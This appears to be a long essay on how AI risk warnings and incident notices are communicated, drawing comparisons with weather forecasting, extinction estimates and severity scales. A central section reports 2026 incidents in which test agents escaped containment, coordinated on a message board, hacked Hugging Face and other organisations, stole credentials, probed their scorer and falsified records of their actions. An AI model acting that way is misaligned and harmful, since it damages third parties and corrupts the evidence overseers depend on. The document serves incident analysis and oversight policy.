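Hubinger's post gave a personal estimate, a lower bound and a ten-year time frame. Some outlets kept all three. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* names the source as an Anthropic safety researcher and includes the ten years. The CBS News headline left out the time frame. Maxwell's opening sentence added a condition to the 10%, "without proper safeguards", that the post does not contain.

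The forecast's time period caused the most confusion. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" above the article, which could mean by 2030, and "within the next decade" in its first paragraph, which means by 2036. The headline of *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's earlier date, producing a forecast that neither had made. Coxon had given no probability, and the article itself credits Hubinger correctly. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, and 10% by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year.

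In the browser title of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), a senior official "admits" that the risk is greater than 10%. The verb presents an opinion as a fact that the company knew and had been hiding.

No headline could have included the evidence, because Hubinger's post gave none beyond the missing plan. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the number. A reporter could easily have asked, and could at least have found out whether "more than 10%" meant something closer to 11% or to 60%.

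### The charge and the replies

The fullest version of the accusation is *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), which a British campaign group published on October 8. Jones argues that AI companies have announced imminent disasters for years, that none has come, and that journalists repeat round numbers without asking for proof. Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", advertising in which a company criticises its own product for being too powerful, and writes that as a result people no longer know what to believe when a new catastrophe is announced. This would be a cry-wolf effect, but Jones offers no data to show that it has happened.

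Some of Jones's examples don't fit the charge of crying wolf because they were failed promises rather than false alarms. Bill Gates predicted the end of spam, Mark Zuckerberg a life in the metaverse and Musk a man on Mars. These are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts from technology executives, but that applies equally to their forecasts of cured diseases. Jones also says there is no evidence of AI improving itself. That claim was already doubtful in October, and in November the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold. A speed-up of that size is still far short of the runaway process that Coxon and Hubinger fear.

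Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a more careful argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Coxon had insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a statement can be both an alarm and an advertisement, whatever the speaker intends. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public, and an investor may reason that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but that doesn't rebut Serazio's argument, which is about the effect of the words.

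A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. The public therefore learns little from an executive who gains from sounding the alarm either way. This weakens the statements by Amodei and Altman more than Coxon's, since Coxon had given up a job in the industry. Hubinger also posted that a company known for safety had no plan for the biggest safety problem, which would be an odd way to advertise to its customers. The warnings did not please investors at first either, and AI shares fell on September 14. Jones replies that companies ask for regulation because it raises costs for smaller rivals.

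None of these motives bears on whether the danger exists. Someone who profits from a warning may still have seen a real danger, but the public should ask for the evidence.

### Three earlier alarms

Whether the industry has cried wolf before depends on what it predicted. People have worried about AI for decades. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control. Three more recent cases come up often or are easy to cite against the industry.

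In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, and by then had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was a false alarm by the Weather Service's scoring, because OpenAI warned about a particular model and the harm did not follow. The delay doesn't explain the absence of harm, because two recent graduates had put their own full-size copy online in August.

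The false alarm did little harm, though, because it only made other researchers wait nine months. OpenAI was also right about the kind of danger. In 2025, according to ABC News, hackers used Anthropic's AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Critics can fairly cite GPT-2 as a case of a company worrying too early, but it isn't evidence about extinction warnings, because OpenAI had not predicted extinction.

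The second case is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published in May 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, so no one can ever check it against events, and its signers can't be shown to be wrong.

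Serazio compares the autumn warnings to another text from 2023, an open letter that demanded an immediate pause in developing the most powerful systems. Neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed. Even Amodei wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to act in the world or for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

The third case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over a leading company's programming early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, already thought 2028 more likely when it came out, and by November 2025 his estimate was around 2030. A year later the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so its dates had moved earlier again.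 The milestones are not identical, but this is a revised forecast rather than a false alarm, since 2027 has not yet begun.

Revisions can still reveal a bad forecaster. If a group's date slipped by one year every year, readers could predict the next slip, so the group should already have corrected for it. An honest forecaster would move the date later and then earlier as evidence came in, but so would someone who overreacts to every new model.

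If nothing has happened by the end of Amodei's 6 to 12 months, which falls between March and September 2027, critics will probably call his worry about the internet the next false alarm. But he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, which might be true even if no swarm ever tried. A probability for an observable event, such as an AI attack that does more than $100 billion of damage, would be much easier to score.

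### Why ten quiet years would prove little

Suppose a reader thinks it equally plausible that the chance of extinction within a decade is 10% and that it is practically zero. Ten years pass and humanity is still here. The first estimate gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 100%. The odds between them shift from 1 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, so the reader's belief in the 10% estimate should fall from 50% to

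0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47%.

A decade without catastrophe would therefore lower the reader's confidence in the warning by three percentage points, from 50% to 47%. Even if the estimated risk were 30%, the highest that Jones mentions, the reader's confidence would fall only to 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%.

Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they make so many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 29 unrelated days, the chance that it never rains is 0.9 to the 29th power, or less than 5%. If all 29 days were dry, people would rightly start to doubt the forecaster. Testing a 10% forecast of extinction within a decade in the same way would take 29 decades, or 290 years.

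Anyone who looks back at extinction warnings will find that none came true, whether the actual chance was 10% or one in a million, because nobody would have survived to record an extinction.

Quiet years are much stronger evidence if the people giving warnings also put probabilities on smaller disasters. A worried researcher might put the chance of a $100 billion AI attack within ten years at 80%, while a sceptic puts it at 10%. If no attack comes in that time, a reader who began by thinking the two views equally likely should favour the sceptic's by 9 to 2, which lowers their belief in the researcher's view from 50% to 18%.

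### Do changing forecasts lose trust?

Forecasters who revise their dates may worry that the public will stop listening. The psychologists Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested this concern using snow forecasts in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020). Participants decided whether to close schools using successive forecasts for the same day. Some pairs of forecasts agreed and others didn't, and some proved more accurate than others. Inconsistency reduced trust, but inaccuracy reduced it more. A forecaster who keeps an outdated figure to look consistent is therefore likely to lose more trust than one who changes it.

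In a second experiment, published in 2023, Burgeno and Joslyn gave half of the participants the probability of heavy snow as well. Inaccurate forecasts again damaged trust, but less when people had the probability. Inconsistency increased trust this time, which slightly surprised the researchers. A changed forecast may have alerted people to the uncertainty. The two experiments found opposite effects of inconsistency, so the effect is probably small or depends on the details.

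Messori, Jewson and Scher (*Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, 2025) suggest telling people in advance how forecasts tend to change. Someone deciding whether to cancel a trip could benefit from knowing, for example, that a one-day forecast of heavy rain is more accurate than a five-day forecast nine times out of ten. They propose ways to measure such changes but do not test the effect on trust. The AI Futures Project could do something similar by printing its earlier predicted dates next to each new one. It could not yet say how often its later forecasts are better, because the main events have not happened. That is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the snow experiments to AI forecasts, since participants in those experiments soon learned which forecast had been right.

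### Are people tired of the warnings?

The best-documented audience is a small one, the roughly 180 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked them before and after the event how likely future AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

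The rise sounds dramatic because the answers came in wide bands. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, and the average rose by only six points. The 15 people who had heard little about the subject moved most, with nine giving a higher answer afterwards and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one.

These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction, so their 50% doesn't show what the public thinks. Nate Soares, one of the two researchers, had co-written the book and was the evening's speaker. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they may include those who left unpersuaded.

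There is weak evidence in the study that hearing the argument many times does not wear people out. If it did, the participants who knew the argument best should have given lower first estimates, but familiarity made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because people tired of the subject would have stayed away.

Polls of the general public include more people but use different questions. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, but they are a different group, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. The Pew Research Center has asked the same question for years. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Concern had levelled off by then, but Pew's question covers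 all kinds of concern about AI, including jobs and privacy.

None of this evidence shows warning fatigue or could rule it out. To test for fatigue, a pollster would need to ask comparable samples about extinction before and after September 2026 and find out how many warnings each person had heard. The events of that month do count against the simple idea that people have tired of warnings. More than three years after the first open letters, a resignation post set off days of headlines, and the UN Security Council planned a meeting on AI. But journalists and diplomats may respond to warnings that ordinary people ignore.

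### Company staff and outside experts

Coxon wrote as though the people building AI generally shared the fear. That was one employee's impression, but there is other evidence of concern inside the companies. Maxwell reports that more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July urging the US government to develop measures for deliberately slowing AI development. The signers were self-selected, and the letter does not show how likely any of them thinks extinction is.

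Outside experts have usually given lower figures than Hubinger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, with no deadline. Hubinger's figure covers a much shorter period than either, so the gap is wider than it looks. But the mean in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, because a sizeable minority of researchers, like Hubinger, gave very high answers.

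Staff might be better informed, since they see models and test results first. They might also be a biased sample, because people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The age of the outside figures is also a weakness, because AI has since advanced faster than many forecasters expected. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade ahead of predictions.

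### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate risk from past frequencies, but extinction by AI has no comparable past events. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with a well-tested theory, but AI has no such theory. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can measure how well a forecaster judges events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

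Defenders of the numbers reply that politicians use probabilities even when they don't state them. Someone who calls the risk negligible or a hoax is also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. Numbers can be useful for unusual events too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. Some commentators were still predicting that Russia would not invade. This example is weaker than it looks, because countries have invaded each other many times and the answer was known within months.

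Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. On extinction, the two sides disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and rarely about present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. If the guests are typical, a forecaster who gave separate probabilities for those steps would help a legislator more than one who gave only the overall probability of extinction.

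How much the total matters depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and value the loss at just $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output. The measure is worth $1 trillion if the risk is 10%, and $38 billion if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%. A $10 billion programme of outside inspections is worth more than it costs at either figure, so a government could adopt it without settling the number, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A $500 billion slowdown would be worth its cost at 10% but would cost far more than it was worth at 0.38%, so the government would have to judge which figure is closer to the truth.

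Amodei objects to a fixed number for another reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Probabilities can still be useful, but each one needs a stated condition. Respondents to the Harvard survey had to assume that companies would go largely unrestrained. Hubinger's post stated no assumptions, so a legislator who reads "more than 10%" can't tell whether the estimate already assumes that Congress will act.

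## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

Amodei based part of his case for slowing down on an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the sealed-off computers meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which some tasks may be impossible. Hundreds of them were supposed to work separately but shared tips on an improvised message board. Without being told to, they took credentials and some private data.

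Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. A weather service does not cause the storms it warns about, but here the public depended on companies to explain their own mistakes while the companies were still working out what had happened.

### Six weeks of announcements

| Date | Who told whom | What they announced | What remained open |
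|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face, to the public | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems | Whose agent it was, and whether it had reached customers' data |
| July 21 | OpenAI, to Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI's models were responsible | The full extent of the attack |
| July 28 | OpenAI, to the public | The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services | Whether the review would find more |
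| July 30 | Anthropic, to the public | Claude models had broken into three organisations | Whether newer models really behave better |
| August 5 | OpenAI, to a security conference | The agents had worked together through a message board | The full findings, still three weeks away |
| August 26 | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research, to the public | Two long reports | The exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents |

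Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before the company knew who had attacked it. The disclosure suggested two possible sources, either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong. The disclosure did not mention a leading AI lab as a possible source, although co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected one, according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform*.

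OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the break-in had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 19 one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm, and a day later staff connected it with the attack.

The early notice was useful despite its gap because OpenAI could check its own alarm against it. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found break-ins going back to April. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI might have traced the attack anyway, but if every company had waited for a complete account, those two victims might never have learned of the break-ins.

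### What the August reports changed

OpenAI (2026) called the findings in its July 21 notice preliminary, and several later changed. It first referred to a "pre-release model", which sounded like an upcoming product. A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The most important change was to the explanation of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the agents were fixed on finding a solution to the test, and that they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. Some also looked for ways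 to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

A regulator would want to know this because stronger isolation might stop agents that look up answers, but agents that falsify their records also damage the evidence investigators rely on. Even in August the two accounts differed in emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, although it also described the agents' worry about the scorer. In July, the phrase "our best explanation so far" would have been more accurate and just as useful.

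The July notice also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the alarm on July 19. But in August OpenAI disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July had not known about the board or understood its importance. Axios reported the missed signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Someone who had read only the July notice could reasonably have believed that the monitoring had worked.

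Some readers misunderstood even the basic facts. OpenAI's headline said the two companies were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", but didn't mention that one partner's models had attacked the other. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation* reported that the incident had happened during joint evaluation work. Readers could also confuse the incident with another one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

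### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It began notifying the three victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30, when it had still not reached one of them.

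The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) emphasised the misunderstanding, which is more accurate, because the models did not have to force their way out. Both articles reported that the models then broke into real systems.

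Anthropic ended its notice by listing how its case differed from OpenAI's, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This is a fair description of the newest model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 much less well, because in all four of its runs that model recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Anthropic reported this in the body of the notice, but in the closing list it mentioned only the model that stopped.

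The six runs involved were about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. The rate could be far higher among runs that had an open connection, but Anthropic did not state how many did.

### How the notices measure up

A person who receives a hazard notice needs to know what happened, how sure the issuer is, who is affected, what to do and when to expect more information.

| | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 21 | Anthropic, July 30 |
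|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Clear, including the way in | Clear, but too firm about the motive | Clear, one incident at a time |
| How sure | Named its main unknowns | "Preliminary", without a list of unknowns | Warned against generalising from three cases |
| Who is affected | Some internal data and credentials; customers uncertain | Hugging Face | Three unnamed organisations, and 15 systems that ran a harmful program |
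| What to do | Replace access tokens, check account activity, email with concerns | Security teams could apply to use OpenAI's models | Other AI companies should review their own tests |
| Next update | No date | When the investigation ends | One transcript within a week |

Only Hugging Face told ordinary users what they could do. Anthropic could have done the same after one of its models published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Anthropic alerted the registry but didn't name the package in its notice, so people who had installed the package couldn't use the notice to check their computers.

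The most common fault, and the easiest to correct, was that none of the companies set a date for its next full update. Readers couldn't tell whether a week without news meant that the danger had passed or that the investigators were still working.

### A close call or a detected event?

The damage was modest. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI's customers lost no data. Whether the attack was a close call depends on how one defines the event. An AI agent did break into another company without anyone telling it to, but if the event is AI agents doing serious harm to the public, this was at most a close call.

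OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the outside investigators, added that it might be the last warning shot we get. Both descriptions forecast that something worse is coming, which a single incident can't establish.

A description of the incident is more informative if it separates the harm, the ability and the failed safeguards. The harm was the theft of credentials and some private data, and a large clean-up. The agents showed that they could find previously unknown security flaws and combine them to take over another company's servers. The isolation failed, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack. OpenAI had also switched off some of the protections in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how often the public versions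 would do it.

### Severity scales and reporting duties

AI incidents have no generally accepted severity scale. According to The Living Library's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD distinguishes incidents, which cause actual harm, from hazards, which could cause harm. This distinction puts the Hugging Face attack in the same category as a shopping scam with a fake celebrity. Researchers have built an AI tool that sorts incident reports by type of harm and severity, but TIME reports that the tool still needs full validation.

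Nuclear regulators have a better model in the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which rates events from 1 to 7 by their effects on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation, and on a plant's layers of protection. An event that hurts nobody can still get a rating if enough of those layers failed. A similar scale for AI could rate the Hugging Face attack low for harm and much higher for failed safeguards.

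Under reporting laws, by contrast, whether an incident must be reported depends largely on whether it caused harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most parts of the law's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could disagree about whether the July agents met that test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to officials, and the public may see little of them.

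By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including this kind of testing.

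### What media counts can and cannot show

No complete official records exist, so people count news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups press reports from around the world into events, and by November it listed about 18,935 events.

The Hugging Face attack appears in at least four OECD entries. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) dates from July 20, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added the four other services. In August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the attack with incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Because entries can repeat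 or combine incidents, the number of entries doesn't show how many incidents occurred.

The totals also depend on what companies disclose. If 50 incidents happen every year and the share that becomes public rises from 10% to 40%, the count rises from 5 to 20 even though the danger hasn't changed. News of Anthropic's April break-ins came out only in July. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes another case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and OpenAI apparently knew for months before it became public in September.

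The same data can support opposite headlines. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* relayed a tenfold rise in monthly reports about AI-generated content, from about 50 in early 2020 to nearly 500 in January 2026. The OECD notes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true because news about AI has grown so much.

Editors' interests also affect the counts. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that right-leaning US outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects. Press reports can show how attention shifts, and OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly uses them to track it across 14 themes.

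Counts of media reports can't show how often AI accidents happen, so they are a poor reference class. They can still reveal a new kind of incident early, as Xavier argues. Before the Hugging Face attack, editors at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents with AI agents in their round-up for February to April 2026.

### METR's proposal and the case for an independent issuer

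METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, in which AI systems act in ways people can't stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

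METR argues more broadly that people outside the companies need evidence as well as conclusions. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is still no settled way to measure loss-of-control risk. An auditor who declares a model safe without giving evidence therefore asks the public to trust a private judgement.

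The July investigation shows that outsiders can add to a company's own account of an incident. Wijk and colleagues explained the motive differently from how OpenAI first had, and they disclosed the limits of their work: three people had spent six days at OpenAI, some of the agents' activity was missing from their data, and they had relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. An outside body could also describe every company's incidents in the same terms, so that Anthropic would not have to compare itself with a competitor.

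But METR is much less independent of AI companies than a weather service is of the weather. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and excluded its response to the attack from the scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators could state whether important material was missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction but not their conclusions. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations had also shaped an earlier project, which gave companies a "silent exit option".

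A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a US plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse.

The access that AI companies voluntarily give outside evaluators has improved since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed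 the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Independent bodies also have practical limits. A statement in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. A group that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for thieves. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents there in 2026, though METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

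Speed is the strongest reason to leave the first notice to the company. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI eight days after its public disclosure and published four weeks later, and Hugging Face's users could not wait that long to replace their access tokens. The company should quickly tell people what it knows, and an independent body with a legal right to the evidence should then establish the causes and rate the severity.

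### A model notice

The following notice describes an invented incident at an invented company, Larkfield. It states likelihood and confidence separately and gives a time for the next update.

> Notice 1, March 3, 2027, 18:00 UTC. We will publish the next notice by 18:00 UTC on March 5, even if we have learned nothing new. On March 1 an AI agent that Larkfield was testing reached the internet and used a stolen password to enter the systems of Parcelwise, a delivery company. It copied about 400 customer records. We shut the agent down at 09:40 today and stopped all similar tests. We are certain that our agent did this, because our records match Parcelwise's. The agent likely (70–90%) entered no other company's systems, but our confidence in that estimate is low because we have checked only a third of our records. We do not yet know why the agent left its task. Parcelwise is writing to the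 400 customers today. Customers who get a letter should change their password and ignore messages that ask for payment. Other customers don't need to do anything for now. Companies that use Dockhand file servers should install today's update, because the agent escaped through a flaw in that software. The known harm is small, but the agent found the flaw without help, and two of our three safeguards failed. We had switched off filters that our public products use, so this incident does not show that those products would do the same.

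A later notice should put any correction at the top.

> Notice 2, March 5, 2027, 17:30 UTC. Correction: the agent entered the systems of two companies, not one. On March 3 we put the chance of this at 10–30%. The second is Tallow Street Dental, and we told its managers this morning. We have now checked all our records and found no others. Tallow Street's patients can call the clinic to ask whether the agent copied their records. We will publish the next notice by 18:00 UTC on March 12.

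## Which weather findings carry over to AI, and which do not

Weather forecasters have several advantages that most people who issue warnings lack. They get frequent feedback because they can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. They have a reference class of thousands of earlier cases. They don't make or sell the hazards they warn about. The public recognises one official issuer, the national weather service, and people who hear a warning usually know how to protect themselves, such as by going down to the basement. A tornado warning can save lives, but it doesn't change whether or where the tornado strikes, so forecasters can score the warning fairly afterwards.

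The seven cases meet these six conditions to very different degrees.

| | Frequent feedback | Reference class | Independent hazard | One recognised issuer | Known protective action | Outcome unchanged by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane cone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate reports | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
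| METR's chart | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI safety reports | No | No | Partly | No | For policymakers | No |
| Extinction warnings | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI incident notices | Partly | No | No | Partly | Sometimes | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. METR doesn't build leading models, but it depends on the companies that build them for access. The International AI Safety Report has independent writers, while each system card comes from the company that made the model. Investigators confirm or correct an incident notice within weeks, but their feedback is about something that has already happened.

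The extinction warnings of September 2026 meet none of the conditions, but weather findings about how people read a sentence or chart may still apply to them, because that depends mostly on the sentence or chart itself. The missing conditions matter a great deal for findings about how people respond to a series of warnings, because that response depends on what followed the earlier warnings and on whether people could act on them.

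### When the forecast changes the outcome

Pandemic forecasting falls between weather and AI forecasting. People who see a forecast of rising infections may stay at home, and a government may close schools, so publishing the forecast can help make it wrong. Suppose modellers project 10,000 deaths if nothing changes, the government imposes restrictions, and 2,000 people die. Nobody can score the projection, because its condition was never met, though newspapers may call it a false alarm.

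*Epidemiological versus meteorological forecasts* (Coughlan de Perez, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) describes how epidemiologists distinguish forecasts from scenarios. Their forecasts give probabilities and usually cover only the next few weeks, so researchers can check them against what happened. For questions about what a policy would do, they use scenarios, which show what would follow from certain assumptions without estimating how likely those assumptions are.

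AI forecasters could divide their work in the same way. They could forecast the longest time horizon that METR will have measured three months from now, and write scenarios for what happens by 2036 if companies build superintelligence without restraint. A scenario suits the second question better because many of the people who gave warnings in September hoped to change that condition.

Covid models also lacked a single recognised issuer. Weather services have a clear mandate to predict rain, but several universities ran the leading Covid models, and no rules set out who should maintain them. The public often saw only one outcome for each policy choice, without a range. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues say this can mislead and frustrate decision-makers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did better by publishing estimates of deaths from several models together.

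Participants in the National Research Council workshop proposed a similar web page for weather that would collect all forecasts of a given type and label each as official or experimental. They warned that conflicting information in a life-threatening situation can lead people to do nothing. AI has plenty of experimental forecasts, but no organisation whose forecast everyone would accept as official.

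### Verdicts on seven findings

The ratings in the evidence column apply to the original research, most of it on weather and climate. The other two columns contain judgements about AI, where almost nobody has run the same tests.

| Finding | Evidence | Capability claims | Incident notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read drawn edges as limits | Strong | Carries over | Rarely applies |
| People rely too much on single lines | Moderate | Carries over to dots and headline figures | Rarely applies |
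| The dual format beats words alone | Strong | Carries over | Carries over to open questions |
| Stated ranges cost little trust | Moderate | Probably carries over | Unknown if the issuer caused the harm |
| False alarms reduce response modestly | Weak | Doesn't carry over | May carry over to repeated alerts |
| Better understanding need not change action | Moderate | Carries over to publics, less to policymakers | Carries over unless the notice tells people what to do |
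| Tiers and impact statements help | Weak | Impact statements may help | Both may help |

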